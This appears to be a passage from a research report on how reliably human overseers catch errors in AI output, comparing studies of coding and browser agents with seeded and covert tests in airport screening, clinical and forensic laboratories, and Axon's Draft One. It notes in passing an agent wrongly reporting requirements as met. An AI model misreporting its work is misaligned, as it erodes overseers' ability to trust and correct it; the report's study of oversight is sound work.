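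Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants as a whole may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew themselves and accepting the model's answer to the rest, which works only as long as people know things that the model does not.

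### Checks that miss the error

Many overseers check an AI system's work, but in ways that could not have revealed the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced how this happens among 36 people supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself.

Each person completed six short Python programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a "silent" defect, which the tests did not catch. Participants had to pass the tests before moving on, but the researchers had told them the tests covered only basic functions.

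Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table shows how far their checking went:

| What the participant did | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that showed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The remaining two fixes were made in other ways. In one task, the agent's code was meant to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the full charge as the balance instead of zero.

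Most of the failures occurred before participants had seen evidence of a defect. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not realise what it meant. A tester who only counted checks would have concluded that participants supervised the agent in 92% of these tasks.

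Participants noticed only slightly more defects than they fixed. Counting the two other fixes, they recognised about 32 defects (45%) and repaired 28. The main results do not include a false-alarm rate, although the 72 tasks with correct code could have provided one, for example through a count of how often participants broke working code.

People also check the wrong things when an agent gathers information for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The errors were the agent's own rather than seeded.

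In one task of the opening study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

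Natural errors are realistic but can be hard to score. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that was enough. Whether this counts as a miss depends on what the participant wanted, and several participants changed their minds about what they wanted during the task.

In their next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong outputs when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. An agent can carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and a flowchart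 does not show this.

The final study compared the old interface with a new one that had the list of requirements built in. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with each interface, and half of the outputs were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the old interface and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people.

The published averages make it possible to separate hits from false alarms:

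| Interface | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 13 of 24 (54%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| New | 13 of 24 (54%) | 0 of 24 (0%) |

Participants caught no more errors with the new interface, and their slightly higher accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The exact 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 24 is about 33% to 74%, and the true uncertainty is larger because each person contributed two of the 24 judgements, so a useful improvement or a harmful decline could easily have gone undetected.

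Participants preferred to check the parts of an answer where they could be sure of the result. Nine of the 12 checked calculations, for example, and some then missed an error elsewhere. Similarly, in the coding study, rerunning an example gave a definite result that was unrelated to the defect. Recording what overseers looked at is useful when a seeded-error test shows a low detection rate, because telling them to check more may only lead them to check more of the parts they can be sure about.

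### Confidence after a miss

In the coding study, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each task. They chose 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. After three tasks, they learned how their solutions had performed, but their confidence in the remaining tasks was no more accurate.

Better presentation can make people more confident when they accept a wrong output. Participants who did so rated their confidence at an average of 3.64 out of 7 with the old Magentic-UI interface and 4.82 with the new one, higher than the 4.23 they gave when they correctly rejected an output. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may be partly responsible. The researchers had written these marks by hand to match the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it.

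People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. A manager judging it by speed and user confidence would have called it a clear improvement.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them look for evidence online. Some also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

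Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people in the coding study caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the five-point scale for the task where they caught it. But people use the scale differently, and those who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. An organisation could use the ratings to spot when an overseer has been less thorough than usual, but not to rank its overseers.

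Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing, and none of them reliably showed whether a participant would fix a defect. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on the silent defects participants resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. Finding the defect must account for some of that difference, since repairing code takes time.

### Failure after a reliable run

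People who supervise an automated car can miss a failure while looking straight at it. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) tested this for Volvo in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, with 106 drivers on a test track. The drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance by itself for about 30 minutes without trouble. Then the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automated car did not avoid.

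The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. With a sample this size, the true rate could be from about 18% to 39%.

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had seen the obstacle but had not understood that they needed to act. After half an hour of the car handling everything, they apparently expected it to handle this too. Driver assistance has changed a great deal since 2018, so the 28% is not an estimate for current cars. The result is still a reason for caution about systems that measure attention by tracking a driver's eyes, because such a system would have classed these drivers as attentive until they crashed.

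People can also get worse at detecting failures the longer they supervise a reliable system. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman (1996) had people monitor automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. People who were also doing other tasks were less likely to notice a failure late in the session than one early in it. Researchers call this decline in monitoring "complacency."

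An error can bring people's attention back, although perhaps not for long. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the two. However, the 11 cases come from only six people, and the tasks in the two groups were not all the same. Participants also caught silent defects about as often before a visible failure as after one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

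Feedback seems to have had a larger effect. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after learning how their earlier solutions had performed. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. One participant said the results had made him suspect a trap. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because no group did both rounds of tasks without feedback.

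This creates a problem for seeded-error tests, because an overseer encounters her first seed after a long run of ordinary work but may already be suspicious when she reaches the second. If the housing-benefit office plants ten errors per caseworker, only the first resembles a rare failure. The office should report the detection rate for first seeds separately. Ten caseworkers would provide only ten first seeds, so the office would need to combine its results with those of other offices to learn much.

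Hour-long experiments cannot show how an overseer's performance changes over years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems weakens the skills that overseers need. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets in handling its failures, which she called an "irony of automation". They base their argument on other people's research and do not measure how quickly detection declines. If they are right, an overseer's score in her first month will overstate her later performance, so the test has to be repeated.

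### How the experiments compare

| Study | Participants | Items containing an error | Errors caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 reviewers | All | About 25% | Not measured |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 reviewers | All | 29% to 33% of major errors | Not measured |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | All | Not reported | Not measured |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 online participants | 25% | 38% | About 18% |
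| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 12 technology workers | 50% | 54% | 8% and 0% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 67%, half of them silent | 39% of silent defects fixed | Not in the main results |

The errors differ too much for these groups to be ranked by detection rate. Within the coding study alone, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task and 8% in another, a difference the researchers had not foreseen when they piloted the tasks. Replacing one task could have changed the overall rate by several points.

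Knowledge of the subject helps. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but the pattern fits the finding that people did best against a language model when they knew things it did not. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An organisation choosing people to check AI-written code should therefore probably prefer good programmers to frequent users of AI.

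Money and warnings were of limited help. Recchia and colleagues told half their participants about a possible £6 bonus, and this had no significant effect. The bonus depended on whether an AI system improved by imitating the participant's questions, so a simpler reward for catching errors might work better. The programmers knew that the tests were incomplete, and the drivers knew the limits of their car, but they could not tell from such general warnings which piece of code to doubt or when to brake.

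People do much better when they are given a specific sign of trouble, such as a failed test and a comment that names the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified such defects. But this mainly shows that people respond to an alarm, and if the software can already detect an error, the human overseer is not the safeguard against it.

All the experiments on AI output used errors that were unrealistically common. At least a quarter of the items contained an error, and every item the teachers saw did. Because of the low-prevalence effect, people might catch fewer errors in a job where one output in 100 is wrong. But some participants made little effort because nothing was at stake, and one programmer said he would have checked more if the tasks had mattered. The published detection rates could therefore be higher or lower than the rates in real work.

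The main strength of the driving study and of Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment is that the failure was rare. Each person supervised a system that worked properly for most of the session and then failed once. This gave only one result per person, so the researchers needed many people and could not say how good any individual was.

The same design would suit AI output. Dissanayake and colleagues would have needed 200 six-minute tasks per person, or about 20 hours of work, to give each of the 36 programmers two silent defects at a prevalence of 1%. Instead, 60 caseworkers could each review 100 drafts, with one seed placed at random among them. At 25 drafts a day, this would take four days. If the system makes almost no errors of its own, the test would measure detection at a prevalence of about 1%, and no caseworker would have seen an earlier seed.

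## Seeded and covert tests in airports and medical laboratories

Airports and laboratories have long tested staff during real work, but these tests can go wrong when staff recognise them. Screeners recognise some fake threats by their appearance and some testers by their faces, and laboratory staff usually know which samples are tests.

### How threat image projection works

Real bombs almost never pass through an airport checkpoint, so many airports use threat image projection (TIP) to add fake ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe a common version. It works like this:

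1. The system holds a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other threats, recorded in advance.
2. While a screener inspects passengers' bags, the software picks a threat from the library, chooses a position and angle for it, and merges it into the X-ray image of a real bag. It has to adjust the colour and brightness to suit the objects that overlap the threat.
3. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat.
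4. If she reports one, a message tells her that it was a projection, and she checks the bag again without it. If she clears the bag, a message tells her that she missed a projected threat.
5. The machine records a hit or a miss, and the airport calculates the share of projected threats she detected.

A missed projection endangers nobody, because the threat was never in the bag.

Another version shows the screener a complete recording of a different bag with a threat inside. Experts can check these recordings beforehand, but the method works only where the screener cannot see the real bag and notice that it doesn't match.

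The seeding rate is a setting in the software. At a rate of one bag in 50, a screener who inspects 1,000 bags will see about 20 projected threats and probably no real bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average hit rate of 88% at the European airport they studied, and they cite earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. These rates cover only the detection of projected threats and leave out false alarms.

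### Consequences for screeners

Airports use the hit rate to decide who needs more training. Under EU Regulation 2015/1998, screeners at many European airports who fall below a minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before they return to work. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has a similar policy. TSA managers must check the results every month and send anyone below a secret target percentage for remedial training, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

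A good screener can miss a monthly detection target by chance. Suppose the target is 80% and a screener sees 20 projected threats a month. If her true detection rate is 88%, she has about an 8% chance of detecting 15 or fewer in any month. She would therefore be sent for training for missing the target about once a year.

Title 49 of the US Code, section 44935(f)(6), requires TSA to carry out operational tests of its screeners. Under section 44935(f)(4), a screener who fails one must stop doing the task it tested until they complete remedial training. TSA defines an operational test as an attempt to smuggle a viable threat item through security at a working airport. This definition covers a covert tester with a dummy bomb but not a projected image, so the training that follows a low projection score comes from TSA policy rather than the statute.

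### Artefacts that give the test away

Riz à Porta and colleagues first asked nine screeners what made projected threats look fake. Five said that the software sometimes put a threat in an impossible position, such as cutting through the heel of a shoe, or at an odd angle that made it seem to float. Four complained of scenes that were physically possible but silly, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. None had noticed a clue outside the image, such as a delay or a noise from the computer.

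The researchers then took a random sample of 600 projected images from 14 X-ray machines, half from winter and half from summer. They included extra images that screeners had missed and corrected for this in the results. Fifty-one professional screeners from the same airport rated the images on a seven-point scale, and at least 12 people rated each image.

| Problem | All images | Threat in a bag | Threat among loose items in a tray |
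|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible position | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Odd angle | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Either of these artefacts | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Unrealistic scene | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Any of these problems | 34% | 8% | 65% |

The screeners largely agreed with each other about positions, angles and scenes. They rarely reported wrong colours, sizes or edges, and when one did, the others usually disagreed.

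Artefacts can inflate the hit rate because a screener who notices a floating object can report it without recognising a bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates detection of real threats for this reason. They did not measure by how much, but their figures allow a rough upper limit. Artefacts appeared in 24% of the images. If screeners caught all of those, the overall hit rate of 88% means they caught 64 of every 76 images without artefacts, or about 84%. Excluding unrealistic scenes as well lowers the rate to about 82%, so the visible problems could have added at most about six points to the hit rate at this airport.

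That limit assumes the raters noticed every clue. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that screeners might react to artefacts they cannot consciously identify. Most screeners have also rarely seen a real bomb on an X-ray, so they may not know when a fake one is the wrong colour.

The larger danger is that artefacts change what screeners look for. Screeners learn from the message after each answer which features belong to projected threats. Someone who learns to search for floating objects will keep a high hit rate but may get worse at finding a bomb that a terrorist has packed properly. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite a 2017 ethnographic study in which screeners recognised some projections because they looked artificial, but nobody seems to know how many screeners rely on this.

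In bags, the threats that screeners missed more often over a year tended to look slightly more realistic. The correlation between a threat's miss rate and its rating for odd angles was −0.29. This could be because artefacts help screeners detect threats, or because flaws are harder to spot in a threat that is hard to recognise. Images also looked more realistic when the bag was cluttered or other objects covered the threat, probably because it is hard to tell from an X-ray which object lies on top.

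As a remedy, Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more threats into bags and fewer onto trays. They would keep some on trays, because otherwise screeners might stop paying attention to trays. Airports could also report the hit rate for bags separately, since only 8% of the images projected into bags looked unrealistic.

### Whether projection makes threats seem more common

Airports use TIP partly to counter the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues' tests of scattered probes suggest that extra targets can counter the effect in the laboratory.

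At a checkpoint, however, the screener learns within seconds that the threat was fake. After a few months she knows that fake bombs are fairly common and real ones almost unheard of. If she can't tell them apart, this knowledge should not matter, because she has to report both. If she can recognise many of the fakes, she may expect threats that look like the fakes while still treating a realistic bomb as very unlikely.

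Projection may also help mainly with the threats it shows most often, as the probes did. The University of Southampton's *Visual search and the prevalence effect* gives the example of an airport screener who looks for both bottles, which are common, and explosives, which are rare and therefore easier to miss. A library made up mostly of gun images could likewise make bombs easier to miss.

GAO reports that TSA analysed several months of projection data and concluded in 2017 that projection is effective at keeping screeners vigilant. GAO's summary includes no comparison of screeners working with and without projection. Such a comparison would need a separate measure of detection, such as covert tests at checkpoints with the software on and off.

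Between 2009 and 2012, TSA installed new X-ray machines at some airports and had to turn off threat image projection for an extended period because the software was incompatible. This gave it an opportunity to compare detection with and without projection, but its covert-test results from those years were probably too unreliable to show whether detection fell.

### Missing records

GAO could not describe national trends in projection scores because TSA's data were too incomplete. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent no results. Some had the software turned off. Others had older X-ray machines that could not upload results automatically, and staff did not send the results by hand. TSA had no procedure for checking whether every airport had reported.

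By 2014 all the airports in the two largest categories were reporting, while the share of small airports that sent nothing had generally risen, so a national average would have overrepresented large airports. Some of the airports that did report may have sent only part of their results, and TSA could not easily tell how much was missing because the number of machines in use kept changing.

Headquarters used the results mainly to maintain the image library. Staff could replace a threat nearly everybody caught with a harder one, and check whether a threat many missed was unrealistically difficult. Changing the library keeps the exercise useful for training but makes scores hard to compare over time. If the average hit rate falls from 88% to 84%, the screeners may have become worse or the library may have become harder. To track performance, an organisation should reserve a fixed set of secret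 images.

TSA did not analyse the scores nationally, because it regarded them as a tool for local managers. Managers at all ten airports that GAO contacted used the scores to decide who needed training. After the audit, TSA issued new instructions and began sending its regional offices a monthly list of airports with missing data. In one region, four airports were on the list for October 2016. Three later supplied their results, and the fourth had too few passengers to produce any.

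TSA also carried out the national analysis that GAO had recommended and decided that projection scores were of little use for designing training because the software inserts threats at random. It preferred to rely on covert tests, practice sessions with X-ray images and intelligence about current threats.

### Covert testers whom staff recognise

A covert test covers more of the job than a projected image does. A tester poses as a passenger and tries to carry a gun or simulated bomb through the checkpoint in a bag or under clothing. Officers may have to operate a body scanner, pat the tester down, or search the bag by hand. They can't identify the test by seeing an object that appears to float on the screen, but they may recognise the tester.

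For years TSA relied on local staff to organise most of these tests, about 6,500 a year. In 2015 it hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports. According to GAO's 2016 audit, screeners did worse on the contractor's tests than on the local ones. TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates were probably too high, and suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret.

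Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said that it was hard to find testers whom screeners would not recognise. One airport relied on state and local government employees and customs officers. A smaller one used new recruits and people from the National Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration and the FBI, because its screeners knew most of the other TSA staff.

TSA redesigned the programme in 2016. Local teams had to recruit testers from outside the airport and vary the day and time of each test. Teams from headquarters then repeated some of the tests so TSA could compare the two detection rates. A large gap would suggest a problem with the local results.

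GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and about 3,600 from the first half of 2018. For checked baggage, the local and headquarters results were close enough to meet TSA's standard. At passenger checkpoints, the local teams recorded higher detection rates than headquarters in all three half-year periods, by more than TSA allowed each time. The detection rates are classified.

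A plausible reason for the difference between the two settings is that officers who screen checked baggage don't usually see the passenger. They can't recognise a tester's face, and there is no nervous supervisor nearby to give the test away.

GAO's auditors watched 22 of these tests and learned how screeners could tell that a test was under way. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during a test, as he normally did. At another, an officer said that screeners often knew about a test because the organisers always hid the threat in the same bag. Screeners passed every local test the auditors watched but failed many of the headquarters tests. The 22 tests were not a random sample, so the contrast only illustrates the national pattern.

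Secrecy may not explain the whole gap. About 80 local teams built their own fake bombs and packed their own bags. TSA sent them instructions and some of the materials, but they had to buy the rest. TSA officials said the resulting variations could make a threat easier or harder to find. If a local team used an easily found bomb and a tester the screeners recognized, each would inflate the detection rate.

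Every quarter, TSA also reported the inflated local results to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, as a measure of how well its officers detected threats.

### How TSA improved its covert tests

A separate TSA office, Inspection, ran tests that GAO judged more favourably. Its testers had detailed stories about why they were travelling. Headquarters experts built all the threats and hid them in the same way each time. Inspection chose airports at random from selected categories and did not tell the local security director until just before the test.

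Inspection also tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because its managers said that once officers at one checkpoint know about a test, nobody can reliably keep the news from the others. For the same reason, testers were not allowed to return to an airport within a set period, and analysts excluded results from officers who had faced the same item before. These rules make each test more work. Testing one scenario, bombs in carry-on luggage, took 280 tests.

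In December 2018 TSA stopped using headquarters tests to check local ones. GAO reports that TSA's own review found neither set of results reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 TSA began a new programme called Index Testing, with specially trained teams, standard threat items and a sample of airports chosen to represent the country.

Explaining an officer's failure was harder than recording it. Testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or not treating the procedure as important. GAO watched testers choose the same cause for most failures, and the testers said they picked it by default after ruling out the other two. TSA later replaced this system with a list of causes tied to the procedure being tested.

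TSA was slow to fix some of the weaknesses it found. From 2015, Inspection submitted nine weaknesses to an internal process for resolving them, but the process had formally resolved none by September 2018. In some cases TSA took up to seven months just to decide which office should start work. It has since set a 60-day limit for assigning responsibility and drawing up a plan.

### Official findings and leaked failure rates

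The best-known covert tests of American airports took place in April and May 2015. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who is independent of TSA, sent testers through checkpoints with disabled handguns and simulated explosives hidden on their bodies. The government disclosed the purpose of the tests and said they had revealed weaknesses, but classified the results.

In June 2015 ABC News reported leaked results showing that testers had got past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of 96%. According to a photo caption in Truthout, the screeners had missed weapons and explosives in nearly all of the tests. After the news, the Department of Homeland Security replaced TSA's acting head and ordered the agency to revise its procedures and retrain its officers.

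If the leak is accurate, the system detected three threats in 70 attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 12%. This is a detection rate for the whole checkpoint, because testers had to get items hidden under their clothing past a body scanner, its software and the officer who responded to any alarm. If the scanner raised no alarm, the officer would have had little reason to search. The result therefore isn't comparable with the 88% hit rate for projected images, where the threat was on the screen and the screener only had to see it.

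The inspector general, John Roth, told a congressional subcommittee that the failures had surprised neither his office nor TSA, because TSA's internal tests had shown similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. This seems to conflict with the inflated scores that local teams recorded, but Roth may have meant TSA's separate "red team" tests, which probe the whole security system.

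The next round of tests also produced a mix of official and leaked information. The unclassified summary from the inspector general's office (DHS OIG, 2017) says that covert tests found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and that the office made eight recommendations. It gives no failure rate, but International Airport Review reported that a source had told ABC News the rate was around 80%. Good Morning America reported that TSA accepted the findings, but that does not confirm the leaked number.

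A fall from 96% to 80% is not evidence that security improved, because the items, hiding places and airports may have differed, and both numbers come from anonymous sources. Details of later audits have been kept just as secret. HSToday describes covert tests of checked-baggage screening that also found weaknesses in performance, procedures and equipment, but the results and all three recommendations were withheld.

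The newest audit, another classified round of red team tests, raised serious concerns about checkpoint procedures. The investigators questioned a 2025 policy that lets passengers keep their shoes on. TSA had not responded five months later, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on internal communications given to congressional staff.

There are good reasons to hide which bombs get through, but the secrecy means outsiders cannot check the number of tests, the difficulty of the threats or the false-alarm rate. The leaked percentages therefore support only the general conclusion that covert testers have often succeeded.

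### Declared tests in clinical laboratories

Medical laboratories face a different problem, because the tests they are given are mostly not secret. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues cite airport projection and laboratory samples as precedents for planting flaws in AI systems' work. They correctly say that clinical laboratories must process samples with undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, but the laboratory normally knows that these samples are a test.

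The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require proficiency testing for US laboratories that perform anything beyond the simplest tests. The detailed rules are in Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 493, Subpart H. For most substances, an approved organiser sends five samples three times a year, and the laboratory must get at least 80% of the results right. The pass mark is 100% for blood groups, where a mistake can kill a transfusion patient.

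The rules are meant to make staff treat the samples like any others. The people who normally do the work must test them, with the usual methods and no extra repetitions. They may not discuss the results with another laboratory before the deadline, or send the samples elsewhere for analysis. The director and the person who ran the test must sign a statement that they followed the normal routine. But an inspector can't easily tell whether a technician cleaned the machine more carefully before testing the samples.

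A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, has performed "unsuccessfully". The first time this happens, the government may require only training or technical help, unless patients are in immediate danger. Otherwise it can stop the laboratory from performing that kind of test or cancel its Medicare payments. A laboratory that deliberately sends test samples to another laboratory can lose its certificate for at least a year.

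A single round of five samples is a weak test, so results over repeated rounds matter more than any one score. A laboratory that gets 80% of its results right in the long run has a 74% chance of passing a given round, and one that gets only 60% right has a 34% chance.

Subpart H also requires a test of individuals that closely resembles a test of overseers. Everyone who examines cervical smears for cancer must take a two-hour, ten-slide test each year and score at least 90%. Someone who fails takes another ten-slide test. After a second failure, she needs remedial training, and colleagues must re-examine her slides until she passes a 20-slide test. If she fails that too, she must stop examining smears until she has completed at least 35 hours of further education and passed another 20-slide test.

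Each set of ten slides must include at least one with a low-grade abnormality and one with a high-grade abnormality or cancer. The examinee therefore knows that at least 20% of the slides are abnormal, a much higher share than in ordinary screening, and that her job may depend on finding them. This gives her a reason to look longer and flag more than she normally would, so the test is a better measure of her ability to recognise abnormalities than of how often she does so in routine work.

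### What changes when staff don't know

To measure how much advance notice of a test affects a laboratory's results, testers can send samples disguised as patients' own. Hansen, Caudill and Boone did this for the US Centers for Disease Control in *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985). They had methadone clinics submit prepared samples under this disguise to 13 laboratories that tested the clinics' urine samples.

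The laboratories missed many of the drugs, with error rates ranging from 11% to 94% on samples that contained barbiturates and from 0% to 100% on samples that contained cocaine. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew were evaluations than with routine ones.

The study is old, and drug testing has changed a lot since then, so its error rates are weak evidence about laboratories today. The wide range still shows why a clinic needs to know its own laboratory's error rate rather than rely on an average, since one laboratory might find cocaine every time and another might never find it.

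Blind samples are now part of some official programmes. US government guidelines on drug tests for federal employees require agencies to include blind samples among the specimens they send to laboratories, at a rate of at least 3%. This is one of the few schemes with a published seeding rate. A blind urine sample is easy to disguise because it arrives in a numbered bottle like all the others. Blind tests of forensic laboratories are harder to disguise because each sample has to come with a made-up crime.

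### Houston's invented cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has probably come closest to making test cases indistinguishable from real ones. No law requires the programme, which the center started in 2015 following recommendations the US National Academy of Sciences made in 2009. The center also still takes the declared tests that its accreditation requires.

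Staff in a separate quality division invent the cases. They study how evidence in each field normally arrives, prepare a sample with a known answer, and submit it through the usual channels. The evidence might be blood from a supposed drunk driver, a bag of drugs, a fired bullet or a set of fingerprints. Because the case goes through every ordinary step, it can reveal a mislabelled tube or a badly written report as well as a wrong analysis.

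Hundl, Neuman and colleagues reported the results in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2020). Between 2015 and 2018 the centre submitted 973 blind samples and completed 901. Analysts discovered that 51 of the completed samples, about 6%, were tests.

The 6% is lower than the 24% of projected airport images with visible artefacts, but the two figures measure different things. The airport's screeners knew that every image was a projection and were looking for faults, while Houston's analysts had to become suspicious during ordinary work. Some analysts may also have guessed without telling anyone, so 6% is probably a minimum.

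Blind cases can expose errors that declared tests would not. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) examines two and a half years of Houston's fingerprint tests, which included 376 prints in 144 invented cases. Examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, but they made other kinds of error that a report of false matches alone would have missed.

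The method takes a lot of work. The quality division needs help from the police to make a case look genuine, and it must keep invented suspects out of real investigations and databases. Small laboratories may struggle to do this, especially if the same few people prepare evidence and analyse it.

The housing-benefit office has an easier job because its seeds are copies of closed cases, but it could adopt Houston's practice of counting the tests that staff discover. It could ask caseworkers to mark any draft they suspect is a seed, and count both their right and wrong guesses. If caseworkers mark 20% of both the seeds and the ordinary drafts, they are only guessing. If they mark 20% of the seeds but 1% of the ordinary drafts, they can recognize some of the seeds, and the office should report the detection rate for the unmarked seeds separately.

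## Seeded errors in deployed AI systems, law and policy proposals

At least one AI product already plants errors for its users to remove. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, writes draft police reports from the cameras' audio. The officer who recorded the incident acts as the overseer and must correct the draft before it becomes an official report.

### Squirrels in police reports

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an optional setting called "Intentionally Insert Obvious Errors for Removal". It works like this:

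1. The software transcribes the recording, a language model writes a draft, and the officer reads it in a preview.
2. When she accepts the draft, the software copies it into her report and adds some absurd sentences. In one of Axon's examples, a spy network turns out to be a group of trained squirrels. In another, a game of rock-paper-scissors decides a suspect's fate.
3. If she tries to submit the report or copy the text while any of these sentences remains, the software blocks her.
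4. After removing them, she types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail.

This setting stops officers from submitting a draft without skimming it, but it does not measure how many of the software's real mistakes they catch. Officers must remove every planted sentence before they can submit a report, so the removal rate in submitted reports is always 100%. The share of officers who found all the planted sentences before their first attempt to submit would be more informative, but the audit entries that Axon lists include neither blocked attempts nor removed sentences.

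The planted errors are also much easier to spot than natural ones, since an officer can notice a trained squirrel without remembering the conversation or checking the recording. Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* describes a demonstration by police in Arvada, Colorado, in which an intern pretended to report a stolen car. Draft One wrote "bank pen" when she said she had left a vape pen in the car, and "Martinez" when she spelled her false name M-A-R-T-I-N-E-S. The officer caught both mistakes, but he was demonstrating the software to a journalist only minutes after the conversation. On an ordinary shift, an officer would have to remember the spelling or go back to the recording.

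An officer who knows that her drafts contain planted silly sentences may learn to look only for those. In the laboratory, probes mainly helped people find targets that resembled the probes, so there is little reason to expect planted sentences about squirrels to help officers catch misspelled names.

Axon offers another setting that requires officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft. Removing the planted sentences does not count towards the total, but moving words around does. An officer could therefore meet the requirement by rearranging paragraphs, and an officer with an almost perfect draft would have to make pointless changes.

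Departments disagree about whether the planted errors are worthwhile. Westword reports that police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge, Colorado, use them, while Arvada and Westminster have switched them off. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, Axon told the Frederick police about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

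### Measuring natural errors from saved drafts

In 2025 EFF complained that nobody could audit Draft One properly, because the software deleted the original draft when the officer closed the window. After that, nobody could tell which words the AI system had written or which mistakes the officer had corrected. EFF also found no way to export a list of the officers who had used the software.

Part of this criticism is now out of date. Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers all of a department's officers, and an option, planned for December 2025, to keep the original drafts. Axon says the option supports new legislation requiring police to retain them. But it is off by default and available only to American police. It saves the draft from before the officer began editing, without the planted errors or any intermediate versions.

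A department that switches this option on could measure detection without planting errors. For example, if auditors compared 200 original drafts with the recordings and found 120 errors, 90 of which were gone from the final reports, the officers would have removed 75% of the errors the auditors found. These errors would be real ones occurring at their usual rate, and the officers would not have known which reports the auditors would choose.

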